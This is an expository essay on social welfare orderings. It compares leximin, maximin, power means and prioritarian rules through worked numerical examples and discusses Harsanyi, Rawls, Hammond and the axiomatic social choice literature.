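Consider a set that contains (1, 3, 5), (1, 3, 4) and, for every whole number m from 8 upwards, the point

zₘ = (1 − 5^(−m), 3 + 1/m, 4).

Leximin ranks (1, 3, 5) first because every zₘ has a lowest utility slightly below 1, and (1, 3, 4) has a third utility of 4 instead of 5. But at p = −8, the point z₈ = (0.99999744, 3.125, 4) has a higher power mean than (1, 3, 5). At p = −9, z₈ has a lower power mean than (1, 3, 5), but z₉ has a higher one. The same holds for every larger m: zₘ has a higher power mean than (1, 3, 5) at p = −m.

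This follows from comparing the sums of p-th powers at p = −m, where the vector with the smaller sum ranks higher. Relative to (1, 3, 5), the slightly lower first entry of zₘ adds about m × 5^(−m) to the sum. The third entry, 4 instead of 5, adds less than 4^(−m). The higher second entry subtracts about 0.28 × 3^(−m). The subtracted amount shrinks most slowly as m grows, and from m = 8 onwards it is larger than the two added amounts together.

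So at p = −m the best option in the set is never (1, 3, 5). It is never (1, 3, 4) either, because (1, 3, 5) is better for one member and worse for nobody, so it must be one of the points z. By the proof above, each z ranks below (1, 3, 5) for all large enough m. As m grows, the best option therefore moves to later points in the sequence, which approach (1, 3, 4).

The limit of the best options is therefore (1, 3, 4). It is optimal under maximin, since no option in the set has a lowest utility above 1, but leximin and the Pareto principle both rank it below (1, 3, 5). The theorem about pairs still holds here, but the fact that the ranking of every pair eventually stops changing does not imply that the best option does too.

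On some continuous sets, the maximisers do converge to the leximin optimum. In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) study how connections in a computer network should share its capacity. Any nonnegative rates are feasible if the total on each link is within that link's capacity. They choose the rates with a family of fairness rules that, when all connections have equal weight, maximises the power mean with p = 1 − α. As α grows, the allocation converges to what network engineers call the max-min fair allocation.

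Despite its name, max-min fairness is stronger than maximin. *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness* (Le Boudec, 2021) defines an allocation as max-min fair if nobody's rate can be raised without lowering someone else's that was already no higher. It proves that there is at most one such allocation, and notes that there is always one when the feasible set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and compact (it is bounded and includes its boundary).

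A max-min fair allocation is also the best one under leximin. To compare it with any rival allocation, we can set aside the connections whose rates are the same under both. Let a be the lowest rate among the remaining connections in the fair allocation. The rival either lowers or raises the rate of each remaining connection at a. If it raises one of these rates, then by the definition of max-min fairness it must also lower another rate that was no higher than a. In both cases, some remaining connection gets less than a under the rival, so leximin ranks the rival lower.

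Le Boudec gives an example with two links, each carrying up to 10 megabits per second. One connection uses both links, another uses only the first, and nine more use only the second. Maximising total traffic gives nothing to the connection that uses both. Giving all eleven connections 1 megabit per second satisfies maximin, because ten of them share the second link, but it leaves most of the first link unused. The max-min fair allocation raises the connection that uses only the first link to 9 and leaves the others at 1.

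When we maximise the power mean, the connection that uses both links gets 0 at p = 1, about 0.59 at p = 1/2, 0.91 at p = 0 and 0.994 at p = −1. As p falls further, this amount approaches 1 but never reaches it at any finite p. So in this network the best allocation approaches the leximin optimum, but there is no threshold beyond which the two are identical. The counterexample set is also bounded and includes its boundary, but it is not convex.

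### Hammond's result and the role of separability

The link between extreme inequality aversion and leximin goes back to Hammond's *A note on extreme inequality aversion* (1975). According to Bosmans's *Measuring economic inequality and inequality aversion* (2006), Hammond proved the result only for the power family. Peter Lambert later used 1975 work by Jack Meyer to extend it to a much wider class.

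The wider class contains every ranking that does not depend on whose utility is whose, satisfies the strong Pareto principle, is continuous (small changes in utility do not cause jumps) and is separable. Separability means that the ranking of two options does not depend on the utility levels of members whom the choice does not affect. Each ranking in the class has an equally distributed equivalent, like the one Atkinson defined for incomes. One ranking is at least as inequality averse as another if its equivalent is no higher than the other's for every utility vector. By this measure, inequality aversion rises as p or α falls.

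By Hammond, Meyer and Lambert's result, if x and y have different sorted lists, leximin ranks x above y exactly when the class contains a ranking such that every ranking at least as inequality averse as that one puts x at least as high as y. The result does not depend on the particular formula.

The proof for the power mean already contains the main idea. Separability lets us cancel the members in the first k − 1 positions. Once |p| passes the threshold, the power mean of the remaining entries of y, which is their equivalent under that ranking, is below xₖ. A more averse ranking can only lower this equivalent. The equivalent of the remaining entries of x stays at or above xₖ, because all of those entries are at least xₖ.

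Without separability the argument fails at the cancellation. Take the formula

(1 − w) × minimum + w × average,

with w between 0 and 1. Like the power mean, it gives the average at one end (w = 1) and approaches the minimum at the other (w → 0). For B it equals 4 + w and for C about 4 + 2.67w. Both values go to 4, but C is ahead at every positive w. The limit of the rankings compares the lowest utilities first and breaks ties by the average, so its order for the three options is C, B, A, while leximin's is B, C, A. Approaching the minimum is therefore not enough to produce leximin.

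This formula is not separable, because its ranking of two options can depend on the utility of someone the choice does not affect. The first member has 4 under both B and C. If she had 10 under both instead, the formula at w = 0.1 would give 5.2 for B and about 4.5 for C, which changes the ranking in favour of B. The power mean at p = −10 ranks B above C in both cases, because her term cancels in the comparison.

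Bosmans shows that if we drop separability and keep the other three conditions, sufficiently inequality-averse rankings still all prefer the option with the higher minimum. When the minimums are equal, the rankings may disagree unless one option is better for some members and worse for none. He calls rankings that give this priority to the worst-off "weakly maximin". Leximin is weakly maximin, but so is ranking by the minimum and then by the average. He published the theorem the following year as *Extreme inequality aversion without separability* (2007).

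A weakly maximin ranking may not satisfy someone who wants a strongly egalitarian rule. Bosmans doubts that many people would call ranking by the minimum and then by the average extremely inequality averse, since it ignores distribution among options with equal minimums. He adds that such ties are probably common in practice, for example when a tax reform leaves the guaranteed minimum income unchanged. Leximin is the only separable weakly maximin ranking, so the tie-break in the limit comes from separability rather than from inequality aversion alone.

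### Why no single formula gives leximin

For each finite p, the power mean assigns a number to every utility vector. No single p ranks all vectors as leximin does, so we need the limit. The table of gaps shows that whatever p we choose, a small enough g produces a pair that the power mean puts in the wrong order.

No real-valued function can reproduce leximin if utilities can vary continuously. Suppose a function f did so for two members. For every number a between 1 and 2, leximin prefers (a, 4) to (a, 3), so f(a, 4) must be greater than f(a, 3), and there is an interval between the two values. For any larger number b in the same range, leximin prefers (b, 3) to (a, 4), so the whole interval for b lies above the interval for a.

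Every real number between 1 and 2 would thus have its own interval, and these intervals would not overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so each real number between 1 and 2 would be matched with a different rational number. But there are too few rational numbers for this, since they can be listed one after another and the real numbers between 1 and 2 cannot, so the function f cannot exist.

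If the set of options is finite, a real-valued function can represent leximin, because a power mean with its exponent beyond the common threshold does so. The argument that no such function exists applies only when the lowest utility can take a continuum of values and, at each value, leximin can still rank some options above others.

### A second route through rank weights

The formula that mixes the minimum with the average is a weighted sum of the sorted utilities. It gives extra weight to the lowest one and equal weights to all the others, which is why it breaks ties by the average. Weights that fall steeply at every position give a different result. With u₍₁₎ as the lowest utility, u₍₂₎ as the second lowest and so on, consider

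u₍₁₎ + β × u₍₂₎ + β² × u₍₃₎ + … + β^(n−1) × u₍ₙ₎.

At β = 1 this is the sum, and Endriss notes that its ranking converges to leximin as β goes to 0. Each position then has so much more weight than the next that a difference at one position outweighs any differences at the positions above it.

The scores are 1 + 10β + 10β² for A, 4 + 5β + 6β² for B and 4 + 4β + 12β² for C. As β falls, A ranks first until about 0.63, then C until 1/6, then B. The power mean gives the same winners in the same order. These weighted sums are not separable for β between 0 and 1, so separability is sufficient but not necessary for reaching leximin.

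Asheim and Zuber (2011), in *A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams*, extend this approach to an infinite sequence of generations. They discount each generation by its rank from worst-off to best-off rather than by its date. For any two streams of consumption, there is a value of β below which the discounted ranking agrees with leximin, whatever continuous and increasing function turns consumption into utility. A generation with infinitely many others below it has no finite rank, so they have to adapt leximin, and their version ignores the interests of such generations.

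The two routes respond differently to very high utilities. Under the power mean, a member's term shrinks toward zero as their utility rises, so the threshold of 3.11 for B against C would stay the same if C's best-off member had 12 million instead of 12. Rank weights multiply that member's utility by β², so B would win only if β were below about one in 12 million.

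## Whom leximin favours and what that can cost others

Leximin gives priority to the lowest position in the sorted list of utilities, whoever occupies it. Suppose one member has 3, another has 9, and a policy would move 5 units from the second to the first. Leximin ranks the result, (8, 4), above (3, 9) because the lowest utility rises from 3 to 4. If the policy moved 7 units instead, leximin would rank the result, (10, 2), below (3, 9). The transfer would still help the member who is currently worst off, but it would leave the other with only 2.

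Her priority also ends once she catches up. Take the utility vector (2, 5, 9) and 10 units of a resource, each worth one unit of utility to whoever gets it. Leximin gives the first 3 units to the first member and splits the other 7 equally between the first two, giving (8.5, 8.5, 9). Now suppose each unit is worth three units of utility to the third member. Maximizing the sum gives him all 10 units, for a result of (2, 5, 39). Leximin divides the resource exactly as before, because it depends on the levels people reach, not the size of their gains.

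Sometimes no option can improve the outcome for the worst-off. Maximin ranks (2, 3, 20) and (2, 8, 9) equally, for example, while leximin compares the second-lowest values and chooses (2, 8, 9). Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model*, found that such cases are common in practical allocation problems, because resource limits often cap what a few parties can receive. Maximin then ignores how the other disadvantaged parties fare, so Chen and Hooker use leximin, which they call leximax, instead.

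Leximin compares the second-worst-off only when the worst-off are exactly tied. It therefore ranks (2, 8, 9) above (2, 3, 20), but raising the worst-off in the second distribution by 0.01, to give (2.01, 3, 20), reverses the ranking.

### No gain higher up outweighs a loss lower down

Suppose one person has 1 unit and a million others have 1,000 each. Under an alternative, that person has 1.01 and everyone else has 1.02. Leximin ranks the alternative higher, and would still do so if there were a billion others or if each of them had a million units to lose.

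Under the utilitarian sum, a one-unit gain to one person offsets a one-unit loss to any other. Under a power mean with a finite p, the marginal weights give an exchange rate that depends on people's levels but is always finite.

Suppose a larger change would take one person from 2 to 1 and raise others from 10 to 11 each. Under the sum, this is an improvement if at least two people gain. The number required rises to eight at p = 0, 56 at p = −1 and about 16 billion at p = −10, and under leximin no number is enough.

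Negative values of p also limit how much a very large gain can count. At p = −1, each member adds 1/u to the sum inside the power mean, and a smaller sum is better. The fall from 2 to 1 adds 0.5. A member at 10 contributes only 0.1, so her gains, however large, lower the sum by less than 0.1. No gains to five such members can make up for the fall, but large enough gains to six can. At p = 0 there is no such limit, and one member's rise from 10 to 20 exactly balances the fall.

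### Leximin can accept more inequality

Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off, even when this increases inequality. It ranks (5, 5, 50) above (4, 5, 6) because the worst-off member gets 5 rather than 4, although that member has 8 per cent of the total in the first distribution and 27 per cent in the second.

The lowest utility equals the total multiplied by the worst-off member's share. When all utilities are positive, leximin therefore favours an outcome that gives the worst-off a smaller share if the total grows enough to raise the lowest utility. Here the total rises from 15 to 60, so the share could fall to anything above about 6.7 per cent, a quarter of its old value. If the lowest utilities tie, the same arithmetic applies to the second-lowest.

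Bosmans shows that if we compare inequality by cumulative shares, no ranking that satisfies the strong Pareto principle, not even leximin, is at least as inequality averse as all the others.

Critics also make the opposite complaint, that rules like leximin level down, making the better-off worse off to no one's benefit. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, lists this among the major problems of maximin and leximin. Strictly speaking, leximin does not level down, since it ranks (4, 4, 12) above (4, 4, 4). But it also ranks (4.01, 4.01, 4.01) above (4, 100, 100), and people who dislike levelling down will probably still object to taking 95.99 from each of two people so that a third can gain 0.01.

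### When the members are groups

The entries in a utility vector can stand for groups, such as communities, age groups or speakers of different languages. If each group has one entry, leximin gives a group of a hundred people the same priority as a group of a million at the same level. If every person has an entry equal to their group's utility, as in the network study by Rahmattalabi and colleagues, group size affects the leximin ranking only when levels tie. When two options have the same lowest level, the one that leaves fewer people at that level ranks higher.

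A group's average can also hide its own worst-off members. Consider two groups of two people and two policies.

| Policy | First group | Second group | Group averages | Everyone, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 9) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (1, 5, 5, 9) |
| Y | (3, 9) | (4, 4) | (6, 4) | (3, 4, 4, 9) |

Leximin over the group averages chooses X, because the lower average is 5 under X and 4 under Y. Leximin over individuals chooses Y, because the worst-off person has 3 under Y and 1 under X. The total is 20 under both policies, so the choices differ only because one compares groups and the other compares individuals.

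Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that most writers read Rawls's difference principle as leximin, whereas Rawls described it as a limited aggregative principle, which gives absolute priority to a least advantaged group but allows gains and losses within that group to offset each other. Rawls suggested, for example, that the group might include everyone with less than half the median income, and he conceded that any such line is somewhat arbitrary.

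Tungodden and Vallentyne discuss a rule that counts each person's benefits only up to a cutoff, adds them up, and breaks ties by the ordinary total. The choice of cutoff can change which option ranks first. Among the options A = (1, 10, 10), B = (4, 5, 6) and C = (4, 4, 12), A ranks first with a cutoff of 10, B with a cutoff of 5, and C with a cutoff of 4.

These cutoffs are absolute. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that many relative cutoffs, such as the average, bring the principle closer to leximin. They assume that an option is more just if it is better for someone in the least advantaged group and worse for nobody in it. This group includes anyone below the cutoff under either option. They also assume that "more just than" never forms a cycle.

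With the average as the cutoff, two steps lead from (1, 99, 99) to (2, 3, 4). First, (1.5, 1.9, 1.9) is more just than (1, 99, 99), because the first member gains and she is the only one below average in either option. Second, (2, 3, 4) is more just than (1.5, 1.9, 1.9), because everyone gains. So (1, 99, 99) cannot be more just than (2, 3, 4), even though it gives the other two members 96 and 95 units more.

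The argument works because the two people at 1.9 are above the average and so have no protection, although they are barely better off than the worst-off. Tungodden and Vallentyne find that substantial aggregation is possible if the cutoff for protection depends on the lowest benefit level instead of the average. People close to the bottom are then protected, however little the others have.

### Harsanyi's cases and Rawls's replies

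The economist John Harsanyi thought absolute priority for the worst-off was plainly wrong in some cases. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) begins with a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only several months longer even with the drug. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two, while utilitarianism and common sense favour treating the other.

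This case is weaker against leximin than it looks. Suppose that whoever goes without the drug dies, and that we measure utility by the years each patient has left. The options are then roughly (40, 0) and (0, 0.5), with the otherwise healthy patient listed first. The lowest utility is 0 either way, so leximin compares the higher utilities and gives the drug to the otherwise healthy patient. If we instead measure well-being over whole lifetimes, leximin favours whichever patient has had the worse life so far, who could be either of them. Harsanyi states the lexical version of the principle in a footnote but does not apply it to this case.

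Harsanyi's other cases are harder for a defender of leximin to answer. In one, a society can spend its surplus on teaching higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent, or on training a person with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces. The disabled person is worst off either way, so leximin requires the training. Harsanyi then imagines a treatment that would improve such a person's condition very slightly, but is so expensive that some of the most brilliant people would have to go without higher education. Leximin requires the treatment however many people would have to go without.

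According to Harsanyi, Rawls knowingly accepted such implications because he thought they followed from Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi objects that refusing someone resources he has no prior right to is not using him as a means. Even if it were, he argues, denying one person something very important so that another can have something trivial would violate the principle more seriously. Harsanyi seems right, because Kant's principle rules out ignoring anyone's interests but does not imply that the worst-off person's slightest interest should always take priority.

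Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separates maximin as a standard for distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and gives reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. Another of Harsanyi's examples therefore counts against the rule, not the standard. In it, someone must choose between a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. A person following the rule would refuse the Chicago job because the plane there might crash. This is absurd, but it concerns one person's risks rather than the division of benefits among several people.

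Rawls also replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not tell doctors how to treat patients or universities how to treat students. Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense". He said we can replace the two patients with several hundred thousand and ask how a country should divide its medical resources among them. He also asked at what number of people one principle would take over from the other if different principles apply to large and small cases.

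Harsanyi is right that the number of people involved cannot alone determine whether Rawls's principle applies. Rawls's reply is more convincing as a point about what the principle judges. It judges basic institutions by the prospects of a whole group, measured in primary goods, so a slight benefit to one member hardly counts. This protects Rawls's theory from the treatment example, but it doesn't protect leximin over individual utilities, which has none of these restrictions.

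Saving for future generations is a problem for both the difference principle and utilitarianism. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle would require no net saving, because technological progress will make later generations richer anyway, so saving would transfer resources from the poor to the rich. Rawls avoids this by assuming that people care about their descendants, which Harsanyi considers ad hoc. Utilitarianism seems to require far too much saving. In 1928 the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey calculated that it could easily require saving well over half of national income. Harsanyi replies that such calculations exaggerate how much utility later generations would get from higher incomes.

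Harsanyi thinks maximin is a useful approximation, for instance in studies of income tax, because it requires less detailed comparisons of people's utilities. He also expects it to give the same answers as utilitarianism in most everyday situations.

### One large loss against many small gains

The sum also has a difficulty. In an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which Sakamoto quotes, Jones has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. He is receiving extremely painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. But the sum includes each viewer's annoyance, so if the audience is large enough, their total annoyance outweighs his pain.

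A utilitarian can answer with Harsanyi's test for moral judgements, which is to choose as if one had an equal chance of being anyone affected. With a hundred million viewers, the chance of being Jones is about one in a hundred million. People take larger risks for small conveniences, and Harsanyi points out that anyone who refused all such risks could never cross a street. This reply gives some support to policies that expose everyone to a tiny risk, but it is less convincing once the accident has happened and it is certain that Jones, rather than any of the viewers, will suffer.

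Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, call these two problems tyrannies. Under the tyranny of aggregation, tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. Under the tyranny of non-aggregation, a tiny gain to the worst-off person justifies substantial sacrifices by any number of well-off people. *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics* (2010) reports a questionnaire study in which a majority of participants rejected each tyranny.

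Fleurbaey and Tungodden prove that this is harder than it seems. Their argument relies on replication invariance, which requires the ranking of two options to stay the same if we replace each person with the same number of identical copies. The sum, leximin and the power mean all satisfy it.

Suppose that raising one person from 1 to 2 justifies taking 0.01 from each of the best-off people, however many there are. In a population with 1,700 people at 1 and 1,700 at 20, we can then raise the poor people to 2 one at a time, taking 0.01 from each rich person at every step. After 1,700 steps, every poor person has 2, and every rich person has lost 17 units and has 3 left. Each step is an improvement, so the final result is better than the starting point. By replication invariance, (2, 3) is then better than (1, 20).

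We agreed only to losses of a hundredth of a unit, but they have added up to 17 units. With more copies, the same reasoning would justify taking thousands of units from a richer person. The gain can also be as small as we like, provided that for every gain to a worst-off person, we would accept some small loss to all the best-off. Anyone who accepts this condition and replication invariance ends up giving full priority to the worst-off.

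In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne state the conflict as one between two weak conditions. The first is the priority condition just described, which utilitarianism violates. The second, which leximin violates, requires that from any starting point, a small enough loss to one person be worth accepting for large enough gains to everyone else. No ranking can satisfy both conditions and also meet three further requirements: it is replication invariant, "better than" never runs in a circle, and an option is better if everyone does better under it. Fleurbaey and colleagues add that this impossibility holds even under considerably weaker conditions.

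### Prioritarianism and other middle positions

Prioritarianism gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, but never infinitely more. The power mean with any finite p below 1 is prioritarian, because for a fixed number of members it ranks options by the sum of uᵖ/p, or of logs at p = 0. Fleurbaey and colleagues note that many people find prioritarianism an attractive compromise between utilitarianism and leximin, but that it lets trivial benefits to enough well-off people outweigh a significant benefit to the worst-off.

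Some invented numbers show how the two tyrannies depend on p. Suppose Jones has 10 if someone rescues him at once and 1 otherwise, and the interruption lowers each viewer from 10 to 9.99. In the treatment case, suppose the patient rises from 1 to 1.1 and each student who misses out falls from 10 to 2.

| Rule | Number of viewers that balances the rescue | Number of students the treatment can justify sacrificing |
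|---|---|---|
| Sum | 900 | 0 |
| p = 0 | 2,301 | 0 |
| p = −1 | 8,991 | 0 |
| p = −3 | about 332,000 | 2 |
| p = −10 | about 1 trillion | 629 |
| Leximin | No number | Any number |

At p = −3, the rule produces both unwelcome results. An ordinary television audience is large enough to justify leaving Jones where he is, and a gain of a tenth of a unit for the patient justifies taking 8 units from each of two students. Protecting Jones against 100 million viewers requires a p of about −5.8, at which the patient's gain can justify taking 8 units from each of 23 students. Because populations are finite, someone who finds that tolerable may not care that a larger audience would in principle reverse the verdict on Jones.

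Another way to avoid the problem is to give up replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider a "geometric Gini" ranking, which is the rank-weighted sum with β = 1/2, scaled so that the best-off position has a weight of 1, the next 2 and the next 4. The lowest position always has more weight than all the others combined, so a gain to the worst-off outweighs equal losses to everyone else. But a large enough gain to someone better off can still outweigh a small loss to the worst-off.

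The drawback is that its results change with the size of the population. The ranking puts (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 points to 15. With two copies of each person, it puts (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider replication invariance highly plausible and prefer to look for a solution elsewhere.

Rank weights also come close to leximin in a large population. Sakamoto considers a milder version in which each position has about 1 per cent less weight than the one below it, and applies it to the square roots of utilities. In a population of a million where everyone has 100, the rule would not allow one person to fall to 90 even to raise 999,000 others to 300.

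His own proposal adds the total amount by which people fall short of a poverty threshold, counted as a negative number and weighted by λ, to the population's average utility, weighted by 1 − λ. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and can vary with population size. Averaging divides everyone's gains and losses by the population size, but the total shortfall is not divided, so a poor person's shortfall keeps its weight however many others there are. A large gain to one poor person can therefore outweigh a small loss to everyone else. The rule satisfies neither replication invariance nor the stronger demand that large gains to some fixed number of people always outweigh a small loss to one. Sakamoto proves that this demand conflicts with priority for the worst-off even without replication invariance.

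Sakamoto also finds a case where his rule goes wrong. In a very large nation that he calls Omelas, λ is 0.2 and the poverty threshold is 0. If one person has −100 and everyone else has 200, the score is about 140. If that person has 0 and everyone else has 100, it is about 80. The rule therefore ranks the first outcome higher, even though one person has a terrible life so that the rest can have 200 instead of 100. Capping the value of very high utilities would prevent this, but he notes that large gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing.

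Chen and Hooker use a different kind of threshold, giving priority to parties whose utility is within Δ of the lowest. Their rule is utilitarian when Δ = 0 and leximin when Δ is infinite. They argue that practitioners can interpret Δ more easily than an exponent because Δ is in the same units as utility.

### Arguments for accepting absolute priority

The impossibility results can also serve as a defence of leximin. Sakamoto proves that leximin is the only ranking of options with the same population that satisfies strong Pareto, replication invariance, indifference to whose utility is whose, and a fourth condition. The fourth condition says that for any gain to one person, there is some smaller loss that any number of other people should bear to make it possible, provided they remain better off than she is. This sounds moderate, and a defender of leximin can say that its critics already accept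 most of the conditions that imply it. Sakamoto, however, regards the priority leximin gives to the worse off as extreme and would rather give up replication invariance.

Chen and Hooker restate Rawls's social contract argument, in which people choose a policy without knowing who they will be. It holds that no rational person would accept being the least advantaged under the chosen policy unless she would have been even worse off under any other. Applying the same argument to the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on, leads to leximin. Harsanyi had already used this kind of argument on behalf of people who are better off. He says that someone who misses out on a life-saving drug or a much-desired education for the sake of a trivial benefit to the worst-off person would also have a legitimate complaint.

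A last argument is that any finite exchange rate becomes dangerous when we use it repeatedly. Sakamoto observes that if a small loss to one person is always worth a larger gain to many others, repeating the trade eventually imposes a severe sacrifice on that person. Leximin avoids this by ruling out the first trade whenever the person who would lose is the worst-off. But repetition is equally dangerous to the rich, who each lost 17 units in the earlier example through repeated losses of a hundredth.

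## Axioms that separate leximin from the utilitarian sum

Examples alone do not settle the choice between the sum and leximin, since Jones in the transmitter room is a hard case for the sum and Harsanyi's expensive treatment is a hard case for leximin. Social choice theorists also argue from axioms, which are general conditions on rankings of utility vectors. When only one ranking satisfies every axiom on a list, anyone who rejects that ranking must reject at least one of the axioms. The sum and leximin each have such a list, and the two lists share many axioms.

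### Six axioms

Anonymity requires that swapping members' utilities make no difference, so (1, 10) and (10, 1) are equally good. Strong Pareto requires an option to rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, so (4, 60) ranks above (4, 6).

Separability means that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on the utility levels of members who are equally well off under both. Endriss gives an example in which maximin violates it. Maximin ranks (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) equally because the lowest utility in each is the first member's 1. If she has 11 under both instead, the lowest utilities are 7 and 3, and maximin prefers the first option.

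Continuity requires that if every vector in a converging sequence is at least as good as v, then its limit is also at least as good as v, and the same goes for "at most as good". Leximin violates continuity because it ranks (2.1, 3), (2.01, 3), (2.001, 3) and so on above (2, 10), but ranks their limit, (2, 3), below it.

The other two axioms are about equality. The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle says that moving utility from a better-off member to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them, as when (2, 6) becomes (4, 4). Hammond equity does not require the gain to equal the loss. *Hammond’s Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* (Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes, 2017) states it as the principle that a change is an improvement if the worse-off of two members gains, the better-off loses without falling below the other, and everyone else stays the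 same. So (2, 3) ranks above (1, 100), although one member gains 1 unit and the other loses 97.

| Axiom | Sum | Power mean, finite p below 1 | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong Pareto | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pigou-Dalton | No (always a tie) | Yes | No (sometimes a tie) | Yes |
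| Hammond equity | No | No | No (sometimes a tie) | Yes |

The sum ranks (2, 6) and (4, 4) equally, and maximin ranks (1, 4, 8) and (1, 6, 6) equally, so both violate strict Pigou-Dalton. Both satisfy the weaker version that Endriss uses, which allows ties. Maximin also satisfies a similarly weakened Hammond equity, but the sum and the power means do not. For example, even at p = −10, the power mean ranks (1, 100) above (1.01, 1.02).

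### Why the two limits lose different axioms

Every power mean with a finite p below 1 satisfies strong Pareto, separability and continuity. Maximin, the limit of their values as p goes to −∞, satisfies only continuity. Leximin, the limit of their rankings, satisfies strong Pareto and separability but not continuity.

Strong Pareto can fail in the limit because it requires one option to be strictly better than another, and a strict inequality can become an equality in the limit. The power means of (4, 60) and (4, 6) differ at every finite p, but both approach 4. The limit is still continuous because the power mean is never more than n^(1/|p|) times the minimum, which guarantees a rate of convergence that holds for every vector.

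The number of comparisons an axiom involves affects whether leximin inherits it from the power means. A violation of strong Pareto would involve one pair of vectors, and a violation of separability would involve two. The power mean agrees with leximin on any one or two pairs when p is negative enough. Since the power mean satisfies both axioms at that p, leximin can't violate either. This argument doesn't work for continuity, which involves infinitely many vectors at once. For example, leximin ranks every vector in the sequence (2.1, 3), (2.01, 3), (2.001, 3) and so on above (2, 10). The power mean needs a more negative p to do the same as the first entry approaches 2, so no single p works for the whole sequence.

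No rule can satisfy Hammond equity, strong Pareto and continuity together, so leximin, which satisfies the first two, is not continuous. Hammond equity ranks (1.1, 1.1) above (1, 10), and also (1.01, 1.01), (1.001, 1.001) and so on. Because these points approach (1, 1), continuity would make (1, 1) at least as good as (1, 10), which violates strong Pareto.

Continuity, which Blackorby and colleagues describe as a regularity condition, matters more when we can only estimate utilities. Suppose the worse-off of two members has about 2 under both options, and the better-off member has 3 under the first and 10 under the second. Under leximin, an error of 0.001 in measuring the worse-off member's utility can decide the choice, even though the better-off member's utility differs by 7 between the options. Under a continuous rule, a small error can also change the choice, but only between options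 that the rule ranks as nearly equal.

Blackorby and colleagues give a good argument for separability. They start from a much weaker condition, that the ranking should not depend on how well people did if their lives are already over and went the same way under every option. They prove that this condition implies full separability if we also accept strong Pareto for lifetime utilities, regardless of when people live. This is because we can replace any unaffected member with someone who had the same lifetime utility but died long ago, and under strong Pareto the replacement doesn't change the ranking. If the first member in Endriss's example, with utility 1, died centuries ago, maximin is indifferent between giving the two living members 7 and 8 and giving them 3 and 5, which seems absurd.

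### Comparing gains and comparing levels

Some of the axioms behind the two rules are about information rather than ethics. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) distinguishes several things an observer might be able to compare. If levels are comparable, she can say whether it is better to be one member under option x or another member under option y. If gains are comparable, she can say whether one member gains more than another loses in a move from x to y, even if she cannot say which of them is better off.

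We can express each assumption as a list of changes to the utilities that should not affect the ranking. If only gains are comparable, these include adding a different constant to each member's utilities. Suppose A = (1, 10, 10), B = (4, 5, 6) and C = (4, 4, 12), and we add 100 to the first member's utility under every option. The totals rise from 21, 15 and 20 to 121, 115 and 120, so the sum still ranks A first, then C, then B. Leximin's order changes from B, C, A to A, B, C, because the first member is no longer the worst-off under any option.

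If only utility levels are comparable, we can apply any increasing function to the utilities, as long as it is the same for everyone. Taking square roots keeps the utilities in the same order, so the leximin ranking doesn't change. But the sums of the square roots are 7.32 for A, 6.69 for B and 7.46 for C, so C overtakes A in the utilitarian ranking.

| Change to the utilities | Sum | Leximin | Power mean, finite p other than 0 and 1 | Soft-min, finite α other than 0 |
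|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a different constant for each member | Same ranking | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Add the same constant for everyone | Same ranking | Same ranking | Can change | Same ranking |
| Multiply everyone's by the same positive number | Same ranking | Same ranking | Same ranking | Can change |
| Apply any increasing function to everyone's | Can change | Same ranking | Can change | Can change |

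The sum and leximin don't require utilities to have a meaningful zero or unit. The power mean requires a meaningful zero and the soft-min requires a meaningful unit, as the earlier examples of shifting and rescaling showed.

Blackorby and colleagues make this more precise for rules that, like the power means, add up a transformed utility g(u). Such a rule needs gains in g(u), not in u, to be comparable. At p = −1, for example, moving one member from 1 to 2 must matter exactly three times as much as moving another from 2 to 3. Blackorby and colleagues find such comparisons hard to justify unless g is a straight line, and they count this as an advantage of the sum.

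They also describe a way to supply the missing information. Suppose we can identify, for each person, a life that is neutral in value for them and one that is excellent, and we assign these lives utilities of 0 and 1. If each person's utilities were already fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, these two points determine all the numbers. We can then use any rule based on utility vectors, including a power mean. It is difficult to decide when two people's lives are equally neutral or equally excellent, but that may be easier than comparing their lives at every level.

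### Leximin from conflicts between two people

Peter Hammond published the best-known argument for leximin in *Equity, Arrow's Conditions and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1976). In terms of utility vectors, the result is that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. It does not assume separability or anything about what we can compare. Gravel and colleagues prove a version that also does not assume that the ranking covers every pair of options.

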